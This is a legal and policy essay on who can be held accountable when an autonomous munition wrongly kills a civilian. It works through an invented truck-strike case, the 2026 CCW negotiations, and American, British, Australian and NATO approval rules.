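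The law is also unclear about people who fail to intervene. Suppose the operator sees the truck on a video link, has time to call off the dive, and does nothing. Additional Protocol I requires states to suppress serious crimes that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so. But the negotiators of the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its terms, so it is uncertain whether letting an attack continue would count as committing the crime.

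### Can a machine be a commander's subordinate?

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control. It is separate from liability for ordering a crime. The test is in Article 28, the Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. A prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
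- they did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The "should have known" standard seems useful for autonomous weapons because it includes commanders who didn't know. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test, under which commanders had to have received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks what would count as alarming, and whether one machine's mistake would put the commander on notice about that machine alone or about every machine of the same model. For the munition in the invented case, the answer should be every copy with the same software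 and target profile, since they are likely to share the fault. Crootof sensibly argues that knowing autonomous weapons can be unpredictable should not count as notice by itself, because commanders would then also be permanently on notice that their soldiers might commit crimes.

The harder problem is that Article 28 applies only when someone else has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch tests some scholars' comparison of an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier and finds that it fails, because the machine has no intentions and so can't commit the crime that the commander was supposed to prevent. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, as Sparrow also argued, and the ICC can try only human beings. The machine may also act too quickly for anyone to stop it.

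Command responsibility can apply when a subordinate misuses an autonomous weapon, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in concluding that it "would never be available" in situations involving these weapons. Suppose a sergeant deliberately changes a munition's target profile to match buses, and the commander finds out and does nothing. Because the subordinate is the sergeant and the munition is the weapon, Article 28 applies as it would if the sergeant had used a rifle, and the commander's liability depends on whether the commander had effective control over the sergeant. Crootof agrees that a commander who knowingly lets someone use an autonomous weapon for a war crime would be liable, and cites an article by Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher in support.

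Article 28 does not make a commander liable when every human involved was merely careless. The phrase "should have known" lowers the standard for the commander, but the subordinate must still have committed a full crime. If the planner's carelessness is not a war crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28 for failing to notice it.

### What the state owes

A state is responsible for a strike if the strike is attributable to that state and broke one of its international obligations. These conditions come from articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, which lawyers widely accept as reflecting customary law. The conduct of a state's armed forces is attributable to the state, even when soldiers disobey orders. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer assurances against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

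Under these general rules, nobody has to identify a guilty individual, but the injured side must show that the state broke a specific rule, and some rules may themselves require fault. For example, civilians must not be "the object of attack", and Bo and colleagues cite lawyers who think this prohibits only deliberate attacks. The duty to take precautions is more useful here. If the planner could have learned that builders used the area but didn't check, the state probably broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the staff did everything a reasonable commander would have done, the state may not have broken any rule.

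States disagree about pure accidents. The United States told the CCW negotiators that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had earlier told them that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. These positions are probably not complete opposites, because the Swiss statement concerns unlawful acts and leaves open when a malfunction is one, but they would lead to very different discussions with the driver's government.

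A state can also break the law before the war starts. A party to Additional Protocol I breaches its duty to review new weapons if it buys the munition without a proper legal review, even if a private company did all the design work. The company's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. Bo and colleagues write that states rarely bring claims over missing reviews or poor training unless these contributed to a more serious breach.

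Bringing a claim is difficult even when the state is clearly responsible. The driver's government, not the driver's family, would normally make the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states consent. By Crootof's count, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 2016. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

### The proposal for war torts

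A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposed a similar category in international law, "war torts", for serious violations of IHL that make a state responsible without making any individual criminally liable. Crootof agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody would be criminally liable if an autonomous weapon massacred civilians and no person had acted intentionally or recklessly, but thinks this is right because criminal punishment should depend on moral guilt. Crootof wants the state to pay instead.

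The state's liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, so claimants would not have to prove that anyone was careless. One reason is that many people contribute to a weapon's behaviour, so claimants could rarely show whose carelessness caused the harm. Another is that a negligence rule would let a careful state use a dangerous weapon as often as it liked. Under strict liability, the state would pay for each wrongful hit, which would give it a reason to attack less often as well as more carefully. An army would then be less likely to break Simpson and Müller's condition on civilian risk by using an accurate weapon too often. The state could reduce what it owed by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

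Crootof also suggested a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue for victims whose governments preferred not to. Crootof thinks states might accept this because many already make voluntary payments to civilians, and their objection is to admitting guilt. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, for example, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. But Crootof acknowledges that the precedents are discouraging, since states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and few have come into force.

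Human Rights Watch also considered a no-fault scheme, and objected that paying a victim doesn't hold anyone accountable, because nobody is condemned or punished. That is correct, but it is an objection to compensation alone, and Crootof wants war torts to exist alongside war crimes. A stronger objection is that Crootof's 2016 proposal covered only violations of IHL, so a state that took the American view of malfunctions could say that an accident was not a violation and that it owed nothing. Crootof (2022), also titled *War Torts*, removes this difficulty by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The truck driver's family would then have a claim however careful the army had been.

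### Suing the army or the manufacturer

The family could sue in an ordinary civil court. Human Rights Watch examined this route mainly under American law, reasoning that victims who can't win in such a plaintiff-friendly system are unlikely to win elsewhere. The US government can be sued only where it has waived its immunity, and its waiver for torts has exceptions for policy decisions, wartime combat activities and events in foreign countries. A strike on a truck abroad would probably fall under all three.

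Manufacturers share much of this protection. An American court will usually dismiss a claim about a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide any danger unknown to the government. The company can lose this defence if it sold the government a standard product, or if the government rubber-stamped its design. If the company had known that the munition confused radar vehicles with crane trucks and had kept this from the army, it could not use the design defence, but it could still rely on a separate immunity for claims that arise from combat. That immunity protected the maker of a missile that accidentally targeted friendly forces near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

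Without these immunities, the family would sue under product liability law and might allege a manufacturing defect, meaning that the munition did not match its design. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer such a defect, because properly made brakes don't fail. Human Rights Watch argues that a civilian's death doesn't support the same inference, since a weapon that works perfectly may lawfully kill civilians near a military target. This argument is weaker for the truck, because the munition selected it as the target. But the company could reply that software with a known error rate sometimes errs even when it works as designed.

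The family might instead allege a design defect. They would have to show that the design created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. To prove this, they would need expert witnesses and a comparable weapon, and the government might withhold technical details as state secrets. A claim that the company should have given a warning would be against the interests of whoever would have received it, usually the army, and would not help the family if the army already knew of the risk.

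Individual engineers face little risk of prosecution for war crimes. The most suitable charge under the Rome Statute would be aiding a crime, which requires that the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wrote poor software to meet a deadline had no such purpose. Bo and colleagues note that much of an engineer's work may also be harder to connect to the conflict because it may predate the war.

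### Negligence and military discipline

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Some states punish certain war crimes when they are committed negligently. Others treat the same behaviour as an administrative or disciplinary offence. In the United States, the ordinary law on negligent killing may apply to some conduct in war. Soldiers are normally immune from prosecution for acts of war, but only if those acts comply with international humanitarian law. A planner who ignored the duty to take precautions may therefore lose this immunity.

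Military discipline is likely to reach more people than criminal law does. An army can reprimand, demote or dismiss an officer without proving intent, and according to the ICRC's commentary, failing to seek precise information about a target deserves at least disciplinary punishment. Administrative investigators can also identify faults in training or procedure that no single person caused. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) describes the importance of administrative accountability as "overlooked", which seems fair because so much of the legal debate is about war crimes. But the army judges its own members, and the victim's family may never learn the result.

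Negligence can be hard to prove too. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias and confusing interfaces may prevent users from noticing a danger. An operator who trusted the munition's confidence score might have acted much as any other operator would. In that case, the more serious failure may belong to the people who designed the display or the training.

### Four versions of the invented case

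Liability depends mostly on what people knew before the launch. In each version below, the munition destroys the civilian truck and kills its driver.

- **Deliberate misuse.** The commander wants to stop food deliveries and orders the planner to replace the radar profile with one for delivery trucks.
- **Known risk ignored.** The commander has read that the munition mistakes about one crane truck in five for a radar vehicle. The commander knows that builders are using crane trucks in the area, and orders the launch anyway.
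- **Careless planning.** The warning about crane trucks is in the manual, but neither the planner nor the commander has read it. Nobody checks whether civilians are using the area.
- **Unforeseeable failure.** Everyone follows the manual, and thorough tests have found no such error. An unusual combination of low sunlight and a wet metal load makes the truck match the profile.

| Route | Deliberate misuse | Known risk ignored | Careless planning | Unforeseeable failure |
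|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the commander | Guilty | Probably guilty if recklessness is enough; probably not guilty at the ICC | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The commander's superior, under Article 28 | Guilty if the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | Unlikely, because the ICC may find no underlying crime | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| State responsibility | Responsible | Probably responsible | Probably responsible for inadequate precautions | Disputed |
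| Manufacturer, under US law | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Probably immune |
| Discipline or national negligence law | Available, but a criminal trial is more likely | Likely | The main route against individuals | No grounds |

In the deliberate version, the planner is probably guilty as well. The operator's liability depends on whether they knew what the new profile was for. The weapon's autonomy makes little legal difference, because the commander used it to do exactly what they wanted.

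The choice of court matters most in the version with the known risk. A one-in-five chance of attacking each crane truck is serious, but well short of knowing that a civilian will die. The chance of attacking at least one would rise quickly if several were likely to pass the munition, reaching about 89 per cent with ten trucks and independent errors. A prosecutor at the ICC could then argue that the commander knew what would happen in the ordinary course of events. The number of civilian vehicles in the area may therefore matter as much as the munition's error rate.

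If two commanders launch the same munition over the same builders, the one who read the manual's warning and ignored it is more likely to be convicted of a crime than the one who never read it. This gives commanders a reason not to read the manual. Discipline and negligence offences can correct this by punishing people for not knowing what they had a duty to know, but only if the army can establish who received the warning and who opened it.

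Schmitt's position fits the deliberate version of the invented case well, and also the known-risk version if recklessness is enough for liability. Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument when nobody could have foreseen the failure, but its comparison with human soldiers is misleading. It argues that a soldier who commits a crime is liable even if the commander knew nothing, whereas nobody can be punished when a machine does the same thing. But the munition in the invented case misidentified a truck as a radar vehicle, and a soldier who honestly made the same mistake would usually not be guilty of a war crime either. A planner who carelessly sends a pilot to bomb the wrong building also escapes liability under international criminal law. Autonomous weapons may make such cases more common, but the rule existed before them.

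A failure also becomes foreseeable once someone has investigated it. If the army learns that wet metal and low sunlight deceived the munition, and then launches another in the same conditions, it takes a known risk. Human Rights Watch worries about the time before anyone is on notice, when a machine could repeat its error without any commander being liable. That worry is more serious for a cheap munition than for a single large robot, because an army could launch fifty copies with the same fault in one night, before an investigator reached the first wreck.

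## What states have agreed in international talks

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members decided in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts on the subject. They agreed on a short list of principles in 2019 and a longer set of "elements" in September 2026. Neither creates new law, though both partly restate rules that already bind states. But the United States, Russia and China accepted both, so the documents are a fair guide to how much accountability the leading military powers will agree to.

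### The 2019 guiding principles

Under one of the eleven guiding principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle. Under another, states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

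This means the army in the invented case cannot excuse itself by telling the driver's family that the munition chose the truck. But Sparrow agreed that a machine can't answer for a death, and he still found nobody else to hold responsible. To avoid his conclusion, states would have to agree on which people must answer, and the principles are no more specific about this than the chain of command.

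### Accountability in the December 2025 text

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE on LAWS worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version has five parts, called boxes, and Box V is about accountability.

The opening paragraph of Box V expands the 2019 principle. States, parties to armed conflict (which can include rebel groups) and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle. When the Group discussed this paragraph on 2 September 2026, the United States asked to delete the sentence on the life cycle as unclear, although it had accepted almost the same sentence in 2019. Pakistan wanted to keep the sentence, and understood it to make states responsible for both their decisions and the consequences. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging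 Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, contains both statements. Pakistan's interpretation would help the driver's family most in the unforeseeable version of the invented case, where the army made every decision carefully and a civilian still died. However, the interpretation is generous, because the sentence does not mention consequences.

Under the second paragraph, states "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their obligations under IHL, including through a responsible chain of command. Turkey's delegate objected to "must ensure" and proposed "should ensure" or "must uphold" instead, arguing that the law has not settled which individual is criminally responsible, or on what facts, when a system finds and attacks a target without human intervention. The chair replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability because of this difficulty.

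The text doesn't define accountability. If it means criminal liability, Turkey has a point, because a state cannot promise to convict somebody when nobody committed a crime. If it means only a duty to explain, a state can ensure that in every case. The text also doesn't specify who in the chain of command must approve what. States leave that to their own directives.

The third paragraph is about preparing people to use the weapon. States "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in both the guidance and the weapon's limitations. An army can have one of these without the others. In the careless version of the invented case, the army had guidance, since its manual warned about crane trucks, but the planner had never read the warning. Training might have fixed that. An interface that showed the operator an image of the truck alongside the match score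 might also have helped.

Under the fourth paragraph, states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The United States said this misstated existing law, and that states have no duty to prevent violations by other states or parties to a conflict. Turkey wanted to limit the duty to a state's own territory, which could leave out places the state's army controls abroad.

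States objected most to the last paragraph, on internal investigations. Russia wanted to delete it as interference in domestic affairs. The United States said the paragraph presented good practice as an obligation, and proposed replacing "must" with "should". Pakistan saw no problem, because the word "internal" leaves each state free to choose the institution and the procedure. Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is customary law and not purely a domestic matter, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The next day the chair shortened the paragraph to what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript of 3 September.

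Even the December wording, which requires states to investigate incidents that "may involve violations of IHL", has a weakness that nobody seems to have raised. An army that decided on the first day that the truck incident was an honest mistake could argue that there was no possible violation to investigate, even though it usually takes an investigation to find out whether a mistake was honest.

### Operating limits and human control

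Under Box III, which covers the use of autonomous weapons, states must not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. The United States called this rule unclear and said other prohibitions already covered it, while Panama defended it as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

Several measures are worded only as "should". States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should make sure the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including through learning while in use. This would exclude a weapon that behaved like Matthias's Mars rover. States should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

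In the invented case, the driver died even though the planner had set all four limits. Limits make a wrong strike less likely and cap how many can occur, but they can't rule one out. Suppose the munition mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a radar vehicle, and will pass over 100 civilian trucks while searching its 25 square kilometres. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 per cent. Shrinking the area so that the munition passes over only 20 trucks reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. A planner who knows neither the error rate nor the traffic can still set all four limits, but can't estimate the remaining risk.

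These measures are meant to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the text treats as necessary for complying with the law but does not define. The phrase is a compromise between the Pentagon's directive, which refers to appropriate levels of human judgement, and the ICRC and campaign groups, which call for "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a munition over a town, but it also lets an army claim that whatever it did was appropriate to the context.

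In September 2026 the Group changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so the word "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the change because it was clear from the text that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said for the record that it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript from the last day.

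### What changed in September 2026

The Group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair proposed stopping the clock that evening, and delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries had. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

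Human Rights Watch (2026) listed most of the deletions and blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The table shows each provision in the December text and what had happened to it by adoption.

| Subject | December 2025 | By the adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No mention | In the summer draft, but not in the adopted report |
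| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | No mention |
| Design and development | States must take the agreed rules into account at these stages | No mention |
| Making or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
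| Responsibility and accountability | Five paragraphs | Measures remain, after the chair softened the one on investigations |

As the table shows, the December text never contained the four technical terms. The chair added them to the draft for the final session, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed them as "reinstated", so the Group had apparently dropped them once before. States had wavered over the terms for years, so the final deletion did not remove a settled commitment.

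According to IANS, the two delegations removed a provision under which humans would have reviewed military targets identified by AI before an attack. The December text had no such provision. Its nearest equivalent was that a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. A human could do that before launch for a whole mission. If humans had to approve each target after the system had found it, the system would no longer meet the Group's own definition of an autonomous weapon. So the Post was probably describing a version of the broader clause. Losing that clause would still matter, since it was the one that assigned the legal assessment to a human.

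It is also unclear how far the Group narrowed the relevant law. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text refers only to IHL, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. The chair, presenting the report a week later, described the aim of human control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Panama had argued during the talks that such law includes human rights law. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December, affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. The difference matters to the driver's family because human rights law often gives relatives a claim of their own, which IHL mostly does not.

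### Why traceability matters

Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms. It argued that before an attack, someone has to judge from the weapon's anticipated effects whether using it will be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and their judgement is useful only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. In Pakistan's view, nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after an attack unless the weapon is traceable and explainable. It called the terms the "load-bearing connection" between the paragraphs on control and those on accountability.

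In all four versions of the invented case, investigators find a burnt truck and fragments of a munition. To tell deliberate misuse from an unforeseeable failure, they need to know which target profile was on board, who loaded it, what the sensor recorded before the dive, and whether the commander had opened the warning about crane trucks. Without those records, the commander can blame the software, the engineers can blame the planning, and the army can't prove enough to discipline anyone. The munition also destroys its own memory when it hits, so investigators can have its sensor data only if engineers designed it to transmit the data before impact.

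The objections to the terms had substance. Russia said that it didn't understand what they would require in practice, and offered to work on definitions. Turkey pointed out that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system and asked the chair to restore the word "adequately" before "predictable". France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported such a qualifier. The United States offered to leave reliability testing in the text if it was tied to the existing rules on attacks. Since so many delegations were prepared to accept softer wording, it seems unnecessary for the Group to have deleted all four terms.

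The United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" in technical documents generally means that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not that they can trace the weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. It therefore suggested referring only to explainability. But explaining why the software matched a truck to a target profile would not show who had loaded that profile.

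Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that the draft already covered predictability, reliability and explainability in substance, and that traceability was the least represented. It made perhaps the most practical proposal, which was to add a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should retain records "such as operational logs" sufficient to review how the weapon had functioned. This would have avoided the disputed word, but it would have covered the machine better than the people, since a log of the munition's functioning need not include the planner's reasons for choosing the area.

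States can still keep such records, and an army that takes its investigations seriously will have to. But states have lost a sentence that a foreign government or their own parliament could have cited to criticize an army that kept none.

### The November conference

The Group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse its elements and decide by consensus what to do next. The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the Group a mandate to elaborate an international instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it should be binding only after drafting it, as Jurist reported. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some states had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

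The Group may now draft the instrument itself, which is a small advance on its previous mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument". But any of the 128 parties can still block the instrument, so Russia can object again to the paragraph on investigations, and the United States can again ask for the word "should".

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Many of its interventions sought to state the law accurately, and some support human accountability. For example, it objected to wording about the object of an attack "by" autonomous weapons and proposed "by means of", because weapons are not persons and people carry out attacks. Russia holds that existing law applies fully, that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. Neither country rejected the talks,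 and Russia welcomed the September report.

Many more states want a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November, but included states that were merely open to a binding instrument. A group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish negotiating within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Austria argued that more discussion would not settle what the Group had failed to settle, and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law.

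The ICRC supported negotiations on the basis of the summer draft but considered it incomplete. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought they would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic battle. It also wanted to restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, a limit that the chair had removed from an earlier draft. This restriction would have permitted the search for radar vehicles in the invented case. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that accountability requires meaningful human control, and called the November mandate "watered-down". Human Rights Watch was also disappointed in November, although in September it had judged the weakened text good enough to start negotiations.

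### Companies and victims

Box V does not mention the companies that build these weapons. Its wording on "individuals" and "persons" under a state's jurisdiction could include an engineer, but no paragraph sets out what a supplier must disclose to an army or an investigator. IHLYI, an observer organisation, told the Group that the private sector consists of individuals who design, program, test and support the weapons, and that states should consider their responsibility too. The Group removed the references to design and development, which made it harder to argue from the text that these individuals are responsible. It is harder still to apply the text to companies that make targeting support systems, because the Group's definition excludes their products.

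The December text contains rules to protect civilians from attack, but it also leaves out what a state owes victims afterwards. For example, it would not require the army to tell the driver's family what it had found. IHLYI asked states to make it easier to bring claims in civil courts so that victims could obtain full reparation. Peru suggested dropping the word "internal" from the paragraph on investigations, which would have allowed outside investigators.

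## How armed forces and suppliers assign responsibility before use

The negotiators in Geneva left each state to decide who in its chain of command must approve what. Armed forces set these rules partly in standing policies on who may adopt a weapon and partly in the orders for each mission. Their contracts with suppliers also matter, because the people who know most about a weapon's faults often work for the company that made it.

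### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

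At the first review, the officials check the design. For example, the weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. At the second, they check that testers used realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have completed the legal weapon review.

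The munition in the invented case would need both approvals. A supervised ship's gun such as Phalanx would not, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, but this use is autonomous because the planner named a type of vehicle rather than a particular group of vehicles. If the army had bought the munition only for targets that an operator had already picked, letting it search by itself would need a new approval. The combatant commander, who runs American operations in the region, would have to make sure that nobody launched it in that mode without one. An inspector could prove from the paperwork that such a launch lacked approval, even if the munition had hit a radar.

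Combatant commanders must also use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and approval, and the services must certify that its operators are suitably trained. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the careless version of the invented case, where nobody had read the warning about crane trucks, investigators could cite these duties when questioning the planner, the commander and whoever had certified the training.

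The directive is weaker on changes to a weapon. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If engineers retrain the munition's software to recognize a new radar, in practice the service that owns the weapon is the first to decide whether the change is substantial. A working group of officials from across the department advises on the question only when a service asks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver has no time limit, but the duty of care and the testing rules still apply.

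The directive also sets no error rate. It requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and explains that this doesn't mean never attacking anything. This is close to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, but they wanted public authorities to set the level, and the public text gives no figure for how many civilian trucks it is acceptable to attack by mistake. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so that official would be the one to ask for a figure.

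The directive assigns duties before a strike but contains no procedure for investigating a wrongful one. This supports the view of Human Rights Watch (2023) that the directive is an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. People may also fail to follow the department's policies. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's finding that AI projects, some of them for recognizing targets, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Because the directive makes the department's AI principles, including one on traceability, binding on weapons, such lapses are a problem for accountability as well as for engineering.

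### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released it by late that month, according to IANS. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to who must approve what.

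The memorandum only hints at what will change. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A munition that nobody can contact after launch would fail this requirement if corrective action means stopping the current flight, but might meet it if fixing the software before the next flight is enough. Whoever revises the directive will have to choose between these readings, which could determine whether activation can still be the last human decision.

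The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its senior fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. This fairly summarizes the memorandum's intent, but the wording is narrower. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, and do not cover the death of a foreign truck driver. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue.

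In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the revised definition should include any program that directs many drones and can select and engage targets without an operator. People still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone that strikes, they argue, but the program directing the drones may soon choose the targets. The wider definition would help with accountability, because if one program sends out hundreds of cheap drones from different manufacturers, a review of each drone model would miss the software that chooses the targets. But the same program might suggest targets to people one day and attack them by itself the next, so the approval would need to cover its settings as well as its code.

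Congress may add requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators supervise and intervene, and keep records of "target selection data and logic", while the department would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. These record-keeping rules would in effect require traceability without using the word, which American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva three months later. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the weapons work, though the administration had proposed to cut its budget by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without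 specifying what that judgement involves.

The Pentagon is meanwhile changing who holds the jobs. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. A larger change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the services design and test autonomous weapons and the combatant commanders use them. If the new command did both, it would be easier to know whom to summon after the truck driver's death. But the officer who had promised to deliver drones quickly might also decide whether they were ready.

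### Britain, Australia and NATO

By contrast, JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the British Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires the head of each of the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer oversees whether the organisation develops and uses AI in line with the ministry's ethical principles. One of those principles, from 2022, requires the ministry to clearly establish human responsibility for AI systems and define how people will control them. The principle applies from development to disposal, including when the army moves a system to a new setting or combines parts from several suppliers.

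An American investigator would start with the officials who approved the particular weapon. A British investigator could turn to a named officer for the whole organisation, who should be able to explain whether the project assessed its ethical risks and who was responsible for them. That officer probably couldn't explain why the planner chose those 25 square kilometres. The appointment helps to find faults that affect many projects, but it can't replace the commander's duty to answer for a single mission. The appointment would do harm if project managers came to think of ethics as the senior officer's job.

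Australia's most detailed public material is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, advice that the Defence Science and Technology Group published in 2021 and that is explicitly not official policy. It covers who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, and how they record what it did. Its most practical tool is a table in which a project team lists each ethical risk, the action it will take, the deadline and the person responsible. For riskier projects, it also proposes that contractors write a plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements. In 2019, Australia told the CCW negotiators that it controls weapons through a series of measures, from law and design to training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This describes well how armies work, but under such a system each person can assume that someone else made the important check. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in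 government requires agencies to name accountable officials, but exempts the defence portfolio.

NATO adopted six principles for using AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the second, "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The principle doesn't specify which officer is responsible, mainly because NATO's members own most of its weapons and keep their own chains of command. A joint operation can therefore involve one country's planner, another's munition and a commander from a third. Coalitions have long dealt with part of this problem by giving each country a "red card holder", who can refuse to let that country's forces take part in an attack. For the munition in the invented case, the red card holder would have to decide before launch, based on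 a search area rather than a target.

### Authority for a single mission

Officials may have approved the munition years before the commander orders the search for radar vehicles. The authority to use it that day comes through the chain of command.

Senior commanders first issue rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where and against whom their forces may use force. These can be stricter than the law. A general could forbid attacks on any vehicle within 500 metres of a hospital, even if the vehicle is a lawful target. The rules often require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. A human crew would normally make that judgement about the vehicle in front of them, but with an autonomous weapon, somebody has to decide in advance whether the machine's match counts as positive identification.

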